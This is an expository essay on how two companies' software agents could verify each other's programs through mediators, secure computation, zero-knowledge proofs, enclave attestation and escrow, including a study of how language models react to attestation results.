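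Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested a version in which each country is strong with probability 1/2 and war shrinks the pie to 0.7. Countries of equal strength get 0.35 each from a war, and a strong country fighting a weak one takes the whole 0.7. A strong country would therefore accept half the pie from a strong rival but not from a weak one. If it knew nothing about its rival it would expect 0.525 from fighting, so it would refuse an equal split. The optimal mediator follows these rules:

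- If both countries report that they are weak, it recommends equal shares.
- If one reports strong and the other weak, it recommends 0.7 for the strong country and 0.3 for the weak one with probability 5/8, and equal shares otherwise.
- If both report that they are strong, it recommends equal shares with probability 1/2, and otherwise quits, which leads to war.

A strong country that hears "equal shares" can't tell which kind of rival it has. If everyone reports honestly, the rival is weak with probability 3/7 and strong with probability 4/7. Fighting would bring an average of 3/7 × 0.7 + 4/7 × 0.35 = 0.5, so the country gains nothing by rejecting its half.

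The risk that the mediator will quit removes a weak country's incentive to claim to be strong. A weak country expects 0.4375 if it admits its weakness. If it claims to be strong, it does better against weak rivals, but against a strong rival it has an even chance of a war that leaves it with nothing. These effects cancel, so it again expects 0.4375. War breaks out only when both countries are strong and the mediator quits, so the chance of peace is 87.5%.

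An arbitrator who can enforce a settlement can do no better than the mediator. The arbitrator would impose 0.625 for a strong country and 0.375 for a weak one. A mediator can't use that split, because a strong country that knew its rival was weak would fight for 0.7. But a lottery between 0.7 and 0.5, with the mediator's odds, is also worth 0.625 on average, and the strong country accepts either result. Hörner and colleagues prove that the two institutions achieve the same chance of peace throughout their model. If the mediator revealed each side's strength, the chance of peace here would be at most 80%, which is also the most that honest direct talks can achieve with a public lottery.

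Their proof assumes that the mediator keeps the reports confidential, favours neither side and has no information of its own. The mediator also has to quit when its rules require it to, even if a deal is still possible. Without that commitment, it may do no better than direct talks. The private information also has to be about strength, which affects what the rival would get from a war. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay found no advantage for confidential mediation when each side's secret was its own cost of fighting.

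An inspector that could establish strength by reading code wouldn't need the threat of quitting, because nobody could lie to it. It could announce only whether the two sides were equally strong. Each side knows its own strength, so this single bit would tell it the other's, and the parties could settle on equal shares or on 0.7 and 0.3 without ever fighting. The arithmetic for the different arrangements is as follows:

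| Arrangement | Chance of peace | Weak side expects | Strong side expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct talks with honest reports | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.540 |
| Mediator that hears reports and hides weakness | 0.875 | 0.438 | 0.525 |
| Inspector that announces whether strengths match | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| Mediator that verifies strength and hides weakness | 1.000 | 0.475 | 0.525 |

The last row describes a mediator that recommends equal shares to all matched pairs and three-quarters of mismatched ones. Once someone can verify strength, hiding it no longer affects the chance of peace, but it moves 0.075 from the strong side to the weak one. Between the last two arrangements, a weak party should therefore insist on secrecy and a strong one should oppose it.

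### The laboratory test

Casella and colleagues ran 12 sessions at Columbia University, each with 12 people, mostly undergraduates. Each player had a 1/2 chance of being strong in half the sessions and a 1/3 chance in the other half. After ten practice rounds without communication, each group played under three arrangements. In direct talks, players sent each other a message claiming strength or weakness, or stayed silent, and then made demands. With the computer mediator, they sent the message privately to a program that followed the optimal rules, and the laboratory's screen showed those rules throughout. With the human mediator, another participant chose what to recommend.

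| | Direct talks | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Theoretical optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it (1/2 strong) | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Weak players who admitted it (1/3 strong) | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Peace (1/2 strong) | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| Peace (1/3 strong) | 49% | 40% | 46% | 77.8% |

Confidentiality made weak players much more honest, as the theory predicts, but it didn't produce more peace. The computer mediator was no better than direct talks, and the human mediators were significantly worse.

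In the sessions where half the players were strong, honest strong players rejected more than a third of the equal shares the computer offered them. In theory, they are indifferent between accepting and fighting, so even slight dishonesty by others makes fighting the better choice. If one weak player in ten claims to be strong, fighting is worth about 0.503, against 0.5 for accepting. Even with complete honesty, there is a second equilibrium in which strong players reject every equal share, and the chance of peace falls to about 56%.

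Most players lost little by straying from their best strategy, but together their deviations still led to many wars. In those sessions, 93% of players in the strong role and 64% in the weak role gave up less than 5% of their best possible payoff.

Hiding weakness can't be the whole explanation, because peace also fell far short when only a third of players were strong. In that version, the optimal mediator hides nothing from a strong player who reports honestly. It either quits or recommends 0.7, and a recommendation of 0.7 shows that the rival reported weakness. Some strong players claimed to be weak and then rejected the computer's offer. This lowered their own payoffs little or not at all, but it prevented some peaceful settlements.

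An earlier experiment by Andreas Blume, Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim, which Casella and colleagues cite, had more encouraging results. Only one side had private information, and mediation made participants more honest and raised payoffs moderately. Casella and colleagues suggest giving up a little theoretical efficiency so that accepting the mediator's offer is strictly better than fighting. Software agents might follow a delicate strategy more reliably than students do, but they would also need to believe that their rivals were following it. An inspector that reads code avoids part of the problem because it doesn't depend on honest reports.

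### No reasons and no appeal

A bare verdict protects both companies' code, but neither company can tell a mistake from a true finding. Suppose Alder thinks there is a 5% chance that Birch's program violates the condition, and the inspector catches every violation but also rejects 5% of honest pairs. After a rejection, an honest Alder should put the chance that Birch violated the condition at 51%. If Birch is also honest, it will reason the same way about Alder, so a single error is enough to make each company think the other probably tried to cheat. If the initial chance of a violation is only 1%, about five in six rejections are mistakes, but Alder still can't tell which ones, and a dishonest inspector could hide false rejections among them.

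The suspicion may do more damage than the lost exchange. Alder might refuse to deal with Birch again, and the only evidence Birch could offer in its defence is the code it wanted to keep secret.

The inspector could privately tell Birch what was wrong with Birch's own program. If the inspector judges each program separately, this reveals nothing about Alder's code. An honest company could then fix an accidental fault, but a cheating company would learn which line exposed the cheating and could disguise it better next time. Explaining a verdict is riskier when the condition compares the two programs. In the archive sale, if the inspector said the limits were $40,000 apart, each company could work out the other's exact limit.

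Birch could also appeal to a second inspector with the power to overturn a no. If both inspectors wrongly reject 5% of honest pairs and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of honest pairs fail twice. But cheats can appeal too. If each inspector passes 10% of cheating programs, a cheat with two chances gets through 19% of the time. The companies could accept that in their nightly exchange, where even a 50% chance of passing wouldn't make cheating worthwhile, but not if a cheat gained 60 from a single success. And if the two inspectors tend to make the same errors, the second will correct few of the first's.

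Birch is in a better position if the inspector only checks proofs. It can run the same checker on its own proof and find out whether the "no" verdict was wrong about its program. But Birch can't convince Alder with an ordinary proof unless it reveals its program, because Alder needs the program to check the proof.

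## Cryptography in place of a mediator

Birch could give Alder a zero-knowledge proof, which would convince Alder that Birch's program meets the condition without revealing the program. The two companies could also use secure computation, exchanging messages to work out the verdict between themselves. Either method can replace the inspector's reading of the code, but it can't force a company to finish the protocol or to run the program it proved something about.

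### Yao's millionaires

In 1982, Yao, in *Protocols for Secure Computations*, asked how two millionaires could find out which of them was richer without learning anything else about each other's wealth. The archive sale poses the same problem, since a deal is possible if Alder's limit of $800,000 is at least as high as Birch's minimum of $420,000. If the companies count in steps of $100,000 and Birch rounds up, Alder has an 8 and Birch a 5. Yao's protocol for numbers from 1 to 10 then runs as follows:

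1. Birch picks a large random number and encrypts it with Alder's public key, which anyone can use to encrypt but only Alder can undo. Birch subtracts 4 (one less than its own number) and sends Alder the result.
2. Alder takes that number and the nine that follow it, and decrypts all ten. The fifth gives Birch's random number, but all ten look equally random to Alder.
3. Alder divides all ten by the same random prime and keeps the remainders. It leaves the first eight alone, adds 1 to the ninth and tenth, and sends Birch the prime and the ten numbers.
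4. Birch divides its own random number by the prime and compares the remainder with the fifth number. They match, so Alder's limit is at least 5. If the limit had been 4, the fifth number would have been 1 too high.
5. Birch tells Alder the result.

Alder can't tell which of the ten numbers was Birch's. Birch doesn't know what the other nine were, so it can't tell which of them Alder raised. Alder has to divide the numbers by a prime because Birch could otherwise encrypt each number it received and see which ones had changed.

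The messages get longer in proportion to the range of prices, so comparing them to the nearest dollar would take a million numbers. Yao also proved that the parties can compute any yes-or-no function privately, with messages that grow only in proportion to the size of the circuit that computes it. One use he proposed was "oblivious negotiation" over a house, in which the buyer and seller each enter a complete bargaining strategy and learn nothing about the other's except that it is consistent with the outcome.

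### The ideal-world test

Cryptographers call the imaginary world with a trusted third party the ideal world. A protocol is secure if an attacker can achieve nothing by taking part in it that an attacker couldn't also achieve in the ideal world. To prove this, cryptographers usually construct a simulator, which is given only what the attacker would have in the ideal world and produces a fake record of the protocol that no efficient test can tell from a real one. If the simulator can produce the record without Birch's secret, the record can't reveal that secret.

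A simple example is the AND of two private bits. Suppose each company has a 1 if its program meets the condition and a 0 if it doesn't, so the verdict is yes only if both have a 1. They can compute the verdict with oblivious transfer, in which a sender offers two messages and a receiver takes one. The sender doesn't learn which message the receiver took, and the receiver learns nothing about the other message.

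1. Birch offers two messages. Message 0 is always "0", and message 1 is Birch's bit.
2. Alder takes the message whose number matches its own bit.
3. Alder tells Birch what the message said, which is the verdict.

Alder receives 0 if its own bit is 0, and Birch's bit if its own bit is 1. Either way, the bit it receives is the verdict, so the simulator for Alder only has to give it the verdict. For longer computations, the companies split each private bit into two random-looking shares and use oblivious transfer for each AND in the circuit.

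The protocol assumes that both companies follow it, but Alder could lie in the last step. Stronger versions make each company prove that every message follows the rules. No version can stop Alder from entering a 1 for a program that pads its list, or prevent a false price limit in the archive sale, because the same lies could be told to the trusted third party that the protocol replaces. The companies could instead enter their whole programs and put the inspector's procedure inside the circuit, but Birch could still enter an honest program and run a different one.

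### When one party learns the verdict and stops

In Yao's protocol, Birch learns the result before Alder and could withhold it. A protocol is completely fair if neither party can get the result while denying it to the other. In 1986, Richard Cleve proved that complete fairness is impossible in general with only two parties.

Coin tossing shows the difficulty. Suppose Alder and Birch each seal a random bit and then reveal it, with matching bits counting as heads. If Alder reveals first, Birch knows the outcome before revealing its own bit and can pretend that its computer has crashed if the outcome is tails. If Alder then tosses a coin of its own, heads comes up three-quarters of the time instead of half. More elaborate protocols can reduce this advantage, but Cleve proved that none can remove it. His result also rules out a completely fair protocol for XOR, the function that computes whether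 two bits differ, because two parties could use such a protocol to toss a fair coin by entering random bits.

For two decades, cryptographers assumed that no interesting function could escape this limit. Gordon, Hazay and colleagues (2008), in *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, showed that AND, OR and the millionaires' problem all do. Their protocol starts with a secure computation that need not be fair. This gives each company shares that reveal nothing until it combines them with shares from the other. In each of the rounds that follow, Birch sends Alder a share and then Alder sends one back. For AND there are two rounds, and each company's own bit determines when it learns the verdict:

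| | Alder learns the verdict | Birch learns the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Own bit is 0** | Round 1 | Round 2 |
| **Own bit is 1** | Round 2 | Round 1 |

A company with a 0 already knows the verdict is no, so it learns nothing new. If both bits are 1, Birch learns in round 1 that the verdict is yes and could stop before round 2. Alder would then assume Birch's bit was 1 and conclude on its own that the verdict is yes. If Alder has a 1 and stops in round 1, it hasn't learned the verdict. By round 2, Birch already knows the verdict if its bit is 1.

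So a verdict that is an AND of two bits can be completely fair, but Alder would be unwise to use this protocol. If Birch's program violates the condition, Birch can stop early, and Alder will assume that Birch's bit was 1. Under the ideal-world test this isn't an attack, because Birch could have entered a 1 anyway. But once the companies have to support their bits with proofs, Alder will want to treat stopping early as a no.

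The nightly exchange doesn't need complete fairness. If silence counts as a no and Birch stops after learning that the verdict is yes, Alder's program defects, and Birch gets at most 1 when it could have had 4. Stopping is more tempting in the archive sale, where the verdict is worth something in itself. Gordon and colleagues' protocol would be completely fair there, but the number of rounds grows with the number of possible prices, so it would be easy to run with ten prices but slow with a million.

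*Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions*, by Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, gives an exact test for whether a yes-or-no function with a fixed, finite set of inputs can be computed with complete fairness. The test treats the function as a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each input Alder might enter and a column for each input Birch might. A completely fair protocol exists exactly when the rows, multiplied by some weights that sum to 1 and added together, give all zeros or all ones, or when the columns do. AND passes because one of its rows is all zeros. XOR fails because its rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and any such combination of them has entries that sum to 1.

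By the same calculation, a verdict on whether two programs are identical, which was Tennenholtz's original condition for cooperation, also fails. The verdict passes if one company may also enter a blank that matches nothing, because this adds a row or column of zeros. The result applies more naturally to a short list of approved programs than to every program anyone could write. *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon and Katz, 2008) shows that even a weaker kind of fairness is impossible for some functions with enormous ranges of both inputs and outputs. A yes-or-no verdict on whole programs isn't one of these functions, because it has an enormous range of inputs but only two outputs.

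### Replacing the mediator with conversation

Game theorists also study mediators that exchange messages with the players but leave the moves to them. They ask whether the players could reach the same equilibrium by talking among themselves. Lehrer (1996) showed that a very simple mediator, which receives private messages, uses no randomness and makes only public announcements, can produce any correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities.

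*Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2008) works out when players can do without a mediator. Up to *k* of the *n* players may form a coalition to raise their own payoffs, and up to *t* others may do anything, because nobody knows what they want. The equilibrium must give the coalition no reason to deviate and prevent the unpredictable players from harming the rest. Some results need a punishment strategy, which the remaining players can use to leave every deviator worse off than in the equilibrium.

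| Players needed | What else the result assumes | How well conversation replaces the mediator |
|---|---|---|
| *n* > 3*k* + 3*t* | Private channels | Exactly, in a limited number of rounds |
| *n* > 2*k* + 3*t* | Punishment and known payoffs | Exactly, but with no fixed limit on the rounds |
| *n* > 2*k* + 2*t* | A way to broadcast to everyone | Approximately |
| *n* > *k* + 3*t* | Cryptography | Approximately |
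| *n* > *k* + *t* | Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | Approximately |

"Approximately" means that nobody can gain more than a small amount *ε* by deviating, and the players can make *ε* as small as they like. The thresholds are tight, meaning that below each one, some game has a mediator that the players can't replace on those terms by talking to each other, though they may be able to in other games.

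With two self-interested parties, *n* is 2, *k* is 1 and *t* is 0, so the five thresholds are 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and *n* exceeds only the last two. Alder and Birch therefore need cryptography in general, and even with it they can replace the mediator only approximately. If no two players colluded, four could replace a mediator exactly without cryptography or punishment, and three could do it with punishment. These thresholds apply when messages arrive on time. If messages can take arbitrarily long, players cannot tell a slow player from one who has quit. Geffner and Halpern (2021), in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, proved that the threshold for an exact replacement then rises to *n* > 4*k* + 4*t*, so at least five players would be needed instead of four.

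Abraham and colleagues also proved that the running time for two parties must depend on the payoffs in some games. A protocol that hides the real result among decoys illustrates why. Suppose each round is real with probability *α*, and nobody can tell a real round from a decoy in time to act on it. A party that stops in a real round gets 6, one that stops in a decoy round gets 1 because its rival then defects, and one that finishes the protocol gets 4. Stopping yields 1 + 5*α* on average, so *α* can be as high as 3/5 before stopping becomes better than finishing. At that limit, the real round arrives within two rounds on average. If stopping in a real round yielded 60, *α* could be at most 3/59, and the parties would need about 20 rounds on average. Asharov and colleagues' protocol also uses decoys, giving each party verdicts computed from made-up inputs until a secretly chosen round.

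Punishment works only if the parties expect their rivals to carry it out. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, examined an earlier protocol by Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin that replaces an adviser for two players. They worried about empty threats, which a player would not carry out when the time came because doing so would hurt that player too. They propose punishing a player who quits by switching to a Nash equilibrium that is no better for the quitter than finishing. The punisher then has no reason to back down. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is such a punishment.

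Conversation still can't make Alder and Birch cooperate in the bare Prisoner's Dilemma, because the mediator it replaces couldn't either. The conversation can produce a verdict on their programs, but something else has to bind the companies to those programs.

### Proving that a hidden program meets the condition

Birch can start by committing to its program. It adds a long random number to the file, runs the result through a hash function and publishes the output, a short fingerprint. Nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint in a realistic amount of time, so Birch can't later claim that it committed to a different program. The random number prevents Alder from confirming a guess about the code by checking it against the fingerprint.

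Birch now needs a zero-knowledge proof. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of verified computation, distinguishes checking that a program meets its specification from checking that a computer ran a given program correctly. The systems it surveys check that the program ran correctly. Birch can still use one to prove something about its own program. It runs the small proof checker that the inspector would have used, then proves that this run was correct. The statement Birch proves is "I have a program with this fingerprint, and a proof about it that the agreed checker accepts."

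One way to build such a proof uses a secure computation that takes place entirely on Birch's own computer:

1. Birch splits its program and the proof about it into three shares, so that any two of them look random.
2. It simulates three players, each holding one share, who jointly compute whether the fingerprint matches and the checker accepts. It records everything each player sees and sends.
3. It commits to the three records.
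4. Alder picks two of them at random, and Birch opens those two.
5. Alder checks that both players followed the rules, that their messages to each other match, and that the answer was yes.

Two records reveal nothing about the program, because the computation is secure even if two of the three players pool what they know. If Birch has no program that passes, at least one of the three possible pairs contains an error, so Alder catches it with probability at least 1/3. After 40 repetitions with fresh shares, Birch's chance of escaping detection is about one in 11 million. Modern systems use other mathematics to make the proof much shorter but give the same kind of guarantee.

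If both companies do this, they don't need a joint computation. Each programs its agent to treat a missing or invalid proof as a no. This reveals slightly more than a joint verdict, since Alder learns whether Birch's program passes even if Alder's own doesn't. But an honest company that sees a no can tell whether its own proof was at fault, and it can check the proof before sending it.

The method is less useful for a fraud model that nobody can prove anything about. *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data* (Segal, Adi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to test such a model for fairness without seeing it. A model is fair in this sense if its errors or decisions don't differ much between groups of people. A regulator queries the hidden model inside a secure computation and, if the results are good enough, signs a fingerprint of the model. When a customer later sends the model a query, another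 secure computation checks the signature and returns the answer, without revealing the model to the customer or the query to the model's owner.

Alder and Birch could test each other's fraud models on sample accounts in the same way. This would estimate how the models behave on similar accounts, but it would not rule out a backdoor, which a few thousand ordinary accounts would almost certainly not trigger.

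### What a proof costs

In theory, checking a proof can take very little work. By the theorem on probabilistically checkable proofs, a prover can encode any proof so that a verifier needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits, but the prover then does most of the computation. Woodcock and colleagues surveyed 128 papers in October 2022 and reported that tools had become faster by orders of magnitude but still appeared limited to smaller computations, mainly because of the work required of the prover. For secure computation, Segal and colleagues reported in 2021 that fully homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, handled at best a few hundred AND operations per second. At 300 per second, a billion operations would take more than five weeks. Protocols based on exchanging messages were much faster but needed more communication.

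Those figures are four or five years old, and the field had already been improving quickly, so they are a poor guide to prices in 2026. The amount of computation to be proved is easier to estimate. Necula and Lee's proof checks took at most 2.4 milliseconds on a 1996 computer, which is no more than about a million instructions. A module that assembles the list and responds to the verdict might need a longer check, but Birch would have to prove only one run of the checker for each new version of the module.

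A language model does at least one multiplication per weight for every token (roughly, every short word) that it reads. A model with 10 billion weights that reads 1,000 tokens therefore does about 10 trillion multiplications, some ten million times the work of that check. The proof would also cover only one run. It would show that the committed model gave a certain answer to a certain input, but not how the model would respond to any other input. If Birch used a language model to score a million accounts each night, it would have to prove a million runs to show that every score was genuine.

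Alder and Birch can therefore reduce the work by proving facts only about the small module, as they would for an ordinary inspector, and testing the fraud model on samples. Alder still has to trust most of the scores without verification.

### What the companies still have to trust

Abraham and colleagues consider the objection that three companies could hire an auditing firm. They reply that groups on the internet form and change too quickly for that, and may not find a firm they all trust. They also concede that their results shift trust from the mediator to private channels and, in some cases, to the directory of public keys. Birch needs to know that the key it is using belongs to Alder. If an outsider can substitute its own key, Birch may run the protocol correctly with the outsider instead of Alder.

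The two-party protocols also rely on problems that cryptographers believe are hard but can't prove are hard. Gordon and colleagues assume a type of function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret. If someone finds a way to reverse it ten years from now, a company that kept the old messages may be able to recover its rival's code from them. An inspector that really erased its copies would have left nothing to recover. Protocols for four or more players, of whom at most one is dishonest, avoid this risk because they don't depend on hard problems.

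Software is another weak point, since a faulty random number generator could expose everything. But each company can write or commission its own implementation of a published protocol. Birch's secrets are then safe if Birch's software is correct, even if Alder's is malicious. With a single inspector, both companies depend on the same machine. Even with separate implementations, they share the checker and the formal condition, so a mistake in either would affect both.

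Finally, a commitment ties Birch only to a file, so Birch could still run a different program. Each company could encrypt its list every night and attach a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted list is what its committed program produces after a yes. Each could then detect padding in the other's list before the exchange, but not a stale database. Sealed hardware might be able to confirm which program is running with less computation.

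The companies would then have to swap the keys to their lists, and whichever received the other's key first could refuse to send its own. No two-party protocol can make this swap completely fair, because two parties who could swap secret bits fairly could also compute XOR fairly, which is impossible. The companies can limit the advantage of stopping early by dividing each list into 100 batches with separate keys and taking turns to release the keys. A company that stops early then gets at most one batch more than it released, and halving that advantage takes twice as many batches.

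## Sealed hardware, escrow and AI models as inspectors

An enclave is a sealed part of a processor that is meant to hide the code and data inside it even from the machine's owner. The inspector could read Alder's and Birch's programs inside an enclave and then erase them. Each company's agent could also run inside an enclave, which would let the other company check that the inspected program is the one sending the list. Both uses need much less computation than cryptography. But enclaves are vulnerable to physical attacks. Researchers repeatedly broke the enclaves in widely used server processors in 2025 and 2026, and a company that runs its own agent has physical access to the machine.

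### How an enclave shows what it is running

The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and stops other software, including the operating system, from reading or changing it. This alone doesn't help Alder, who can't tell from outside which program the enclave contains. Attestation fills that gap with a signed statement from the hardware. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write it as

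*σ* = Sign(Hash(code), nonce).

The hash is the program's fingerprint, and the nonce is a random number that the party doing the checking has just chosen. The chip signs with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. With an inspector in an enclave, the steps could be as follows:

1. Alder and Birch agree on the inspector's code, and each computes its fingerprint.
2. The host, meaning whoever runs the machine, loads the inspector into an enclave. The inspector creates a pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside.
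3. Alder and Birch each send a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs a statement for each company, containing the fingerprint of the program it loaded, that company's random number and the new public key.
5. Each company checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificates, and checks that the fingerprint and the number are the ones it expected.
6. If everything matches, each company encrypts its agent's code with the public key and sends it. Only the inspector in the enclave can decrypt it.

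The random number shows that the statement is new. Without it, the host could save a statement from an honest session and present it again after loading a different program.

The same method can tie a verdict to the program Birch actually runs. The inspector announces a yes verdict along with the fingerprint of Birch's program. Birch runs the program in an enclave on its own machine, where the program creates a signing key, and the chip attests to both the fingerprint and the key. Alder then accepts only lists signed with that key. Birch's engineers can't copy the key as long as the enclave stays secure.

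### What a valid attestation leaves open

A valid attestation shows that a genuine chip loaded a program with a particular fingerprint, and that the chip signed the statement after the company chose its number. Several other things could still go wrong:

- The program may be faulty. A bad inspector has a fingerprint too, and the signature on it is just as valid.
- The data may be false or out of date.
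- The host may withhold the result, because it controls the machine's power supply and network connection.
- Secrets may leak through side channels, such as how long the program runs or how much electricity it uses.
- Someone may have extracted the chip's signing key, in which case the statement could be a forgery.

An ordinary attestation also says nothing about where the machine is or who can open its case.

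### Escrow

Escrow means holding something for the parties and releasing it only if an agreed condition is met. In many house sales, an agent holds the buyer's money until the seller transfers the title. An enclave can do the same with data. For example, to swap keys at the end of the cryptographic exchange, both companies could deposit them in the enclave, and the program inside would release both or neither.

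The proof that two parties can't make this swap completely fair doesn't apply here, because the enclave is a third participant. But every message from the enclave passes through the host. If Birch is the host, it can receive Alder's key and block the message that carries Birch's key to Alder. The companies therefore need a host that gains nothing from favouring either of them.

### An archive that the buyer can't unread

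Escrow suits the archive sale even better. Alder would like to read Birch's old fraud cases before paying for them, but once it has read them it no longer needs to pay. Economists call this the disclosure paradox and associate it with Kenneth Arrow. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the clockmaker John Harrison, who showed officials his method of finding longitude at sea and then waited forty years for the full reward.

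In their model, an invention is worth *ω* to a buyer who invests in it, and a fraction *α*₀ of that to an inventor who keeps it secret. If the inventor reveals it first, the buyer can take it without paying. So the inventor reveals nothing and gets *α*₀*ω*, and the buyer gets nothing. If the archive is worth $800,000 to Alder, and $420,000 to Birch if it isn't sold, *α*₀ is 0.525.

With an enclave, each side hands its decision to an AI agent:

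1. Alder gives its agent a budget, and Birch gives its agent the archive.
2. Inside the enclave, Birch's agent shows Alder's agent everything.
3. The agents bargain over the price.
4. If both accept, the enclave releases the archive to Alder and the payment to Birch together. If either refuses, it deletes everything.

Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the gain from trade equally. The gain here is $380,000, so the price is $610,000 and each company ends up $190,000 better off. In general, the seller receives a share *θ* = (1 + *α*₀)/2 of the invention's value. For the archive, this share is 76.25%.

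These agents pay and accept on behalf of their owners, so the arrangement is closer to a mediator that acts than to one that only inspects. An inspector could instead check the archive against Alder's requirements and report only yes or no. Stephenson and colleagues raise an objection to cryptographic proofs that also applies to such narrow checks. If a seller proves only that its product can lift 10,000 pounds and burns very little petrol, a buyer expecting a forklift could receive an elephant, which meets both conditions. The buyer has to know what to ask, and an agent that has seen the goods will ask better questions.

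The model assumes that both agents agree on what the archive is worth once it is disclosed. Alder could still understate that value, just as it could understate its price limit to an inspector, and the enclave would not prevent this.

### How valuable a secret the enclaves can protect

Stephenson and colleagues don't treat the hardware as perfect. They propose splitting the secret among enclaves at several providers, so that nobody can reconstruct it without *k* of them. The providers themselves might then collude to steal it. Let *p_k* be the chance that somebody detects a conspiracy of *k* providers, and *C* the penalty each would suffer. Stealing a secret worth *ω* doesn't pay as long as

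(1 − *p_k*) *ω*/*k* ≤ *p_k* *C*.

Their worked example has five providers, any three of which can reconstruct the secret. A breach at one provider has a 0.5% chance of detection. They assume that conspiracies are easier to detect, which raises the chance for three providers to 1 − 0.995⁹, or about 4.4%. The secret is then safe if it is worth no more than 0.138*C*. To estimate *C*, they suppose that a provider caught stealing would lose its entire enclave business. They assume a future market of $15 billion a year with a 25% profit margin. At a 10% discount rate, those profits are worth $37.5 billion, or $7.5 billion per provider, so the secret can be worth up to about $1.03 billion.

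That limit seems high enough for an archive of fraud cases, but it depends on the size of the penalty, which is the only deterrent because the conspirators in this example would escape detection more than 95% of the time. If exposure cost each provider $75 million instead, the limit would fall to about $10 million. With the original penalty but one enclave instead of three, it would be about $38 million. The estimate also applies only to providers that sell confidentiality for a living. If Birch hosted the enclave itself, it would have no such business to lose.

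A seller whose secret is worth more than the limit can reveal only part of it. In the model, both sides still gain from the part the seller reveals.

### When the agents make mistakes

Suppose Alder's agent aims to offer $610,000, but its actual offer is equally likely to fall anywhere within $100,000 of that figure. Birch's agent refuses any offer below $610,000, so half the deals fail, and the rest close at an average price of $660,000. Alder's expected gain is then $70,000, compared with $190,000 with an accurate agent. If Alder tells its agent to aim $90,000 higher, about 95% of deals succeed and Alder's expected gain rises to about $90,000.

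Stephenson and colleagues examine a margin of this kind for much larger errors. They find that a small margin helps the buyer only if the seller's share is below half, which never happens under their bargaining rule. They put more weight on the buyer's budget, which caps overpayment. If the most valuable possible invention is worth 1 and the seller's share is 60%, the buyer breaks even when errors range up to 0.4, or up to 0.6 with a budget cap.

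They are too generous in concluding that the arrangement preserves most of the gains from trade even when agents err badly. Under their acceptance rule, symmetric payment errors of any size prevent half the deals, and both sides lose everything they would have gained from them. Birch's agent could save those deals by accepting any price above $420,000, but then Alder would have good reason to offer $421,000.

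### What language models make of an attestation

The scheme also depends on an agent disclosing more inside an enclave than it would outside. A language model does the same calculation on any machine, so it can learn about its surroundings only from the text it receives. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how ten models respond to such text. Each model played the agent of an inventor and answered a potential buyer's question about the invention. Each model did five runs for every combination of ten inventions and four scenarios, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored each answer from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

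| What the agent had to go on | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that there was no enclave | 0.303 |
| A statement that it was in an enclave | 0.445 |
| The same statement, and an attestation check that passed | 0.468 |
| The same statement, and an attestation check that failed | 0.091 |

A failed check made all ten models disclose less than they did on the bare statement. The drop ranged from 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% for Grok 4. A passed check, which was evidence that disclosing was safe, made little difference on average because the models moved in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.57 to 0.16. GPT-4o disclosed 71% less, and GPT-5.2 hardly changed.

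Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can reliably detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. The claim about detecting danger deserves some caution, because the danger signal was a tool reporting that the check had failed, and a dishonest host would make the tool report success. Any host can also type the bare statement, which raised disclosure by 47% on average without any evidence to support it.

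Bottazzi and Park did none of the runs in a real enclave, to save time and money, and they note that a real enclave would have hidden the answers they needed to score. They also had to assume that an agent that discloses more is more confident in its surroundings, although a model might hold back simply as a bargaining tactic. The question came from an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, in which language models that could negotiate confidentially formed fewer and weaker alliances than models that couldn't.

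Alder and Birch can each use their own computer, rather than their agent, to check the attestation before sending anything secret, because ordinary software can verify a signature exactly. The agent inside the enclave then needs only an instruction to disclose. If it rejects the instruction as untrustworthy and withholds the information, its owner would lose some deals, but disclosing to a fake enclave would do much more harm.

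### A model as the trusted third party

The program in the enclave could be a language model that reads both agents' code. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, calls this a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree on a model, a prompt, and limits on the inputs and outputs. For Yao's millionaires' problem, the prompt asks which of two numbers is bigger, the inputs must be 32-bit integers, and the only permitted outputs are "first" and "second".

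The environment needs three properties. First, it must be stateless, so that the model retains nothing between sessions and can't leak Birch's code later or treat Birch differently because of an earlier case. Second, information must flow only along routes fixed in advance, and the parties must be able to verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are in force. Third, the model must be competent and trustworthy enough for all the parties to accept its answers. Sealed hardware can help with the first two, but it can't make a model competent.

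| | Cryptographic protocol | Model in a sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| **Best suited to** | Precisely defined calculations | Loosely defined questions about text and other messy data |
| **Trust rests on** | Mathematical assumptions, and in some protocols on parties not colluding | The model's ability and the environment's security |
| **Computing cost depends on** | The size of the circuit | The cost of running the model |

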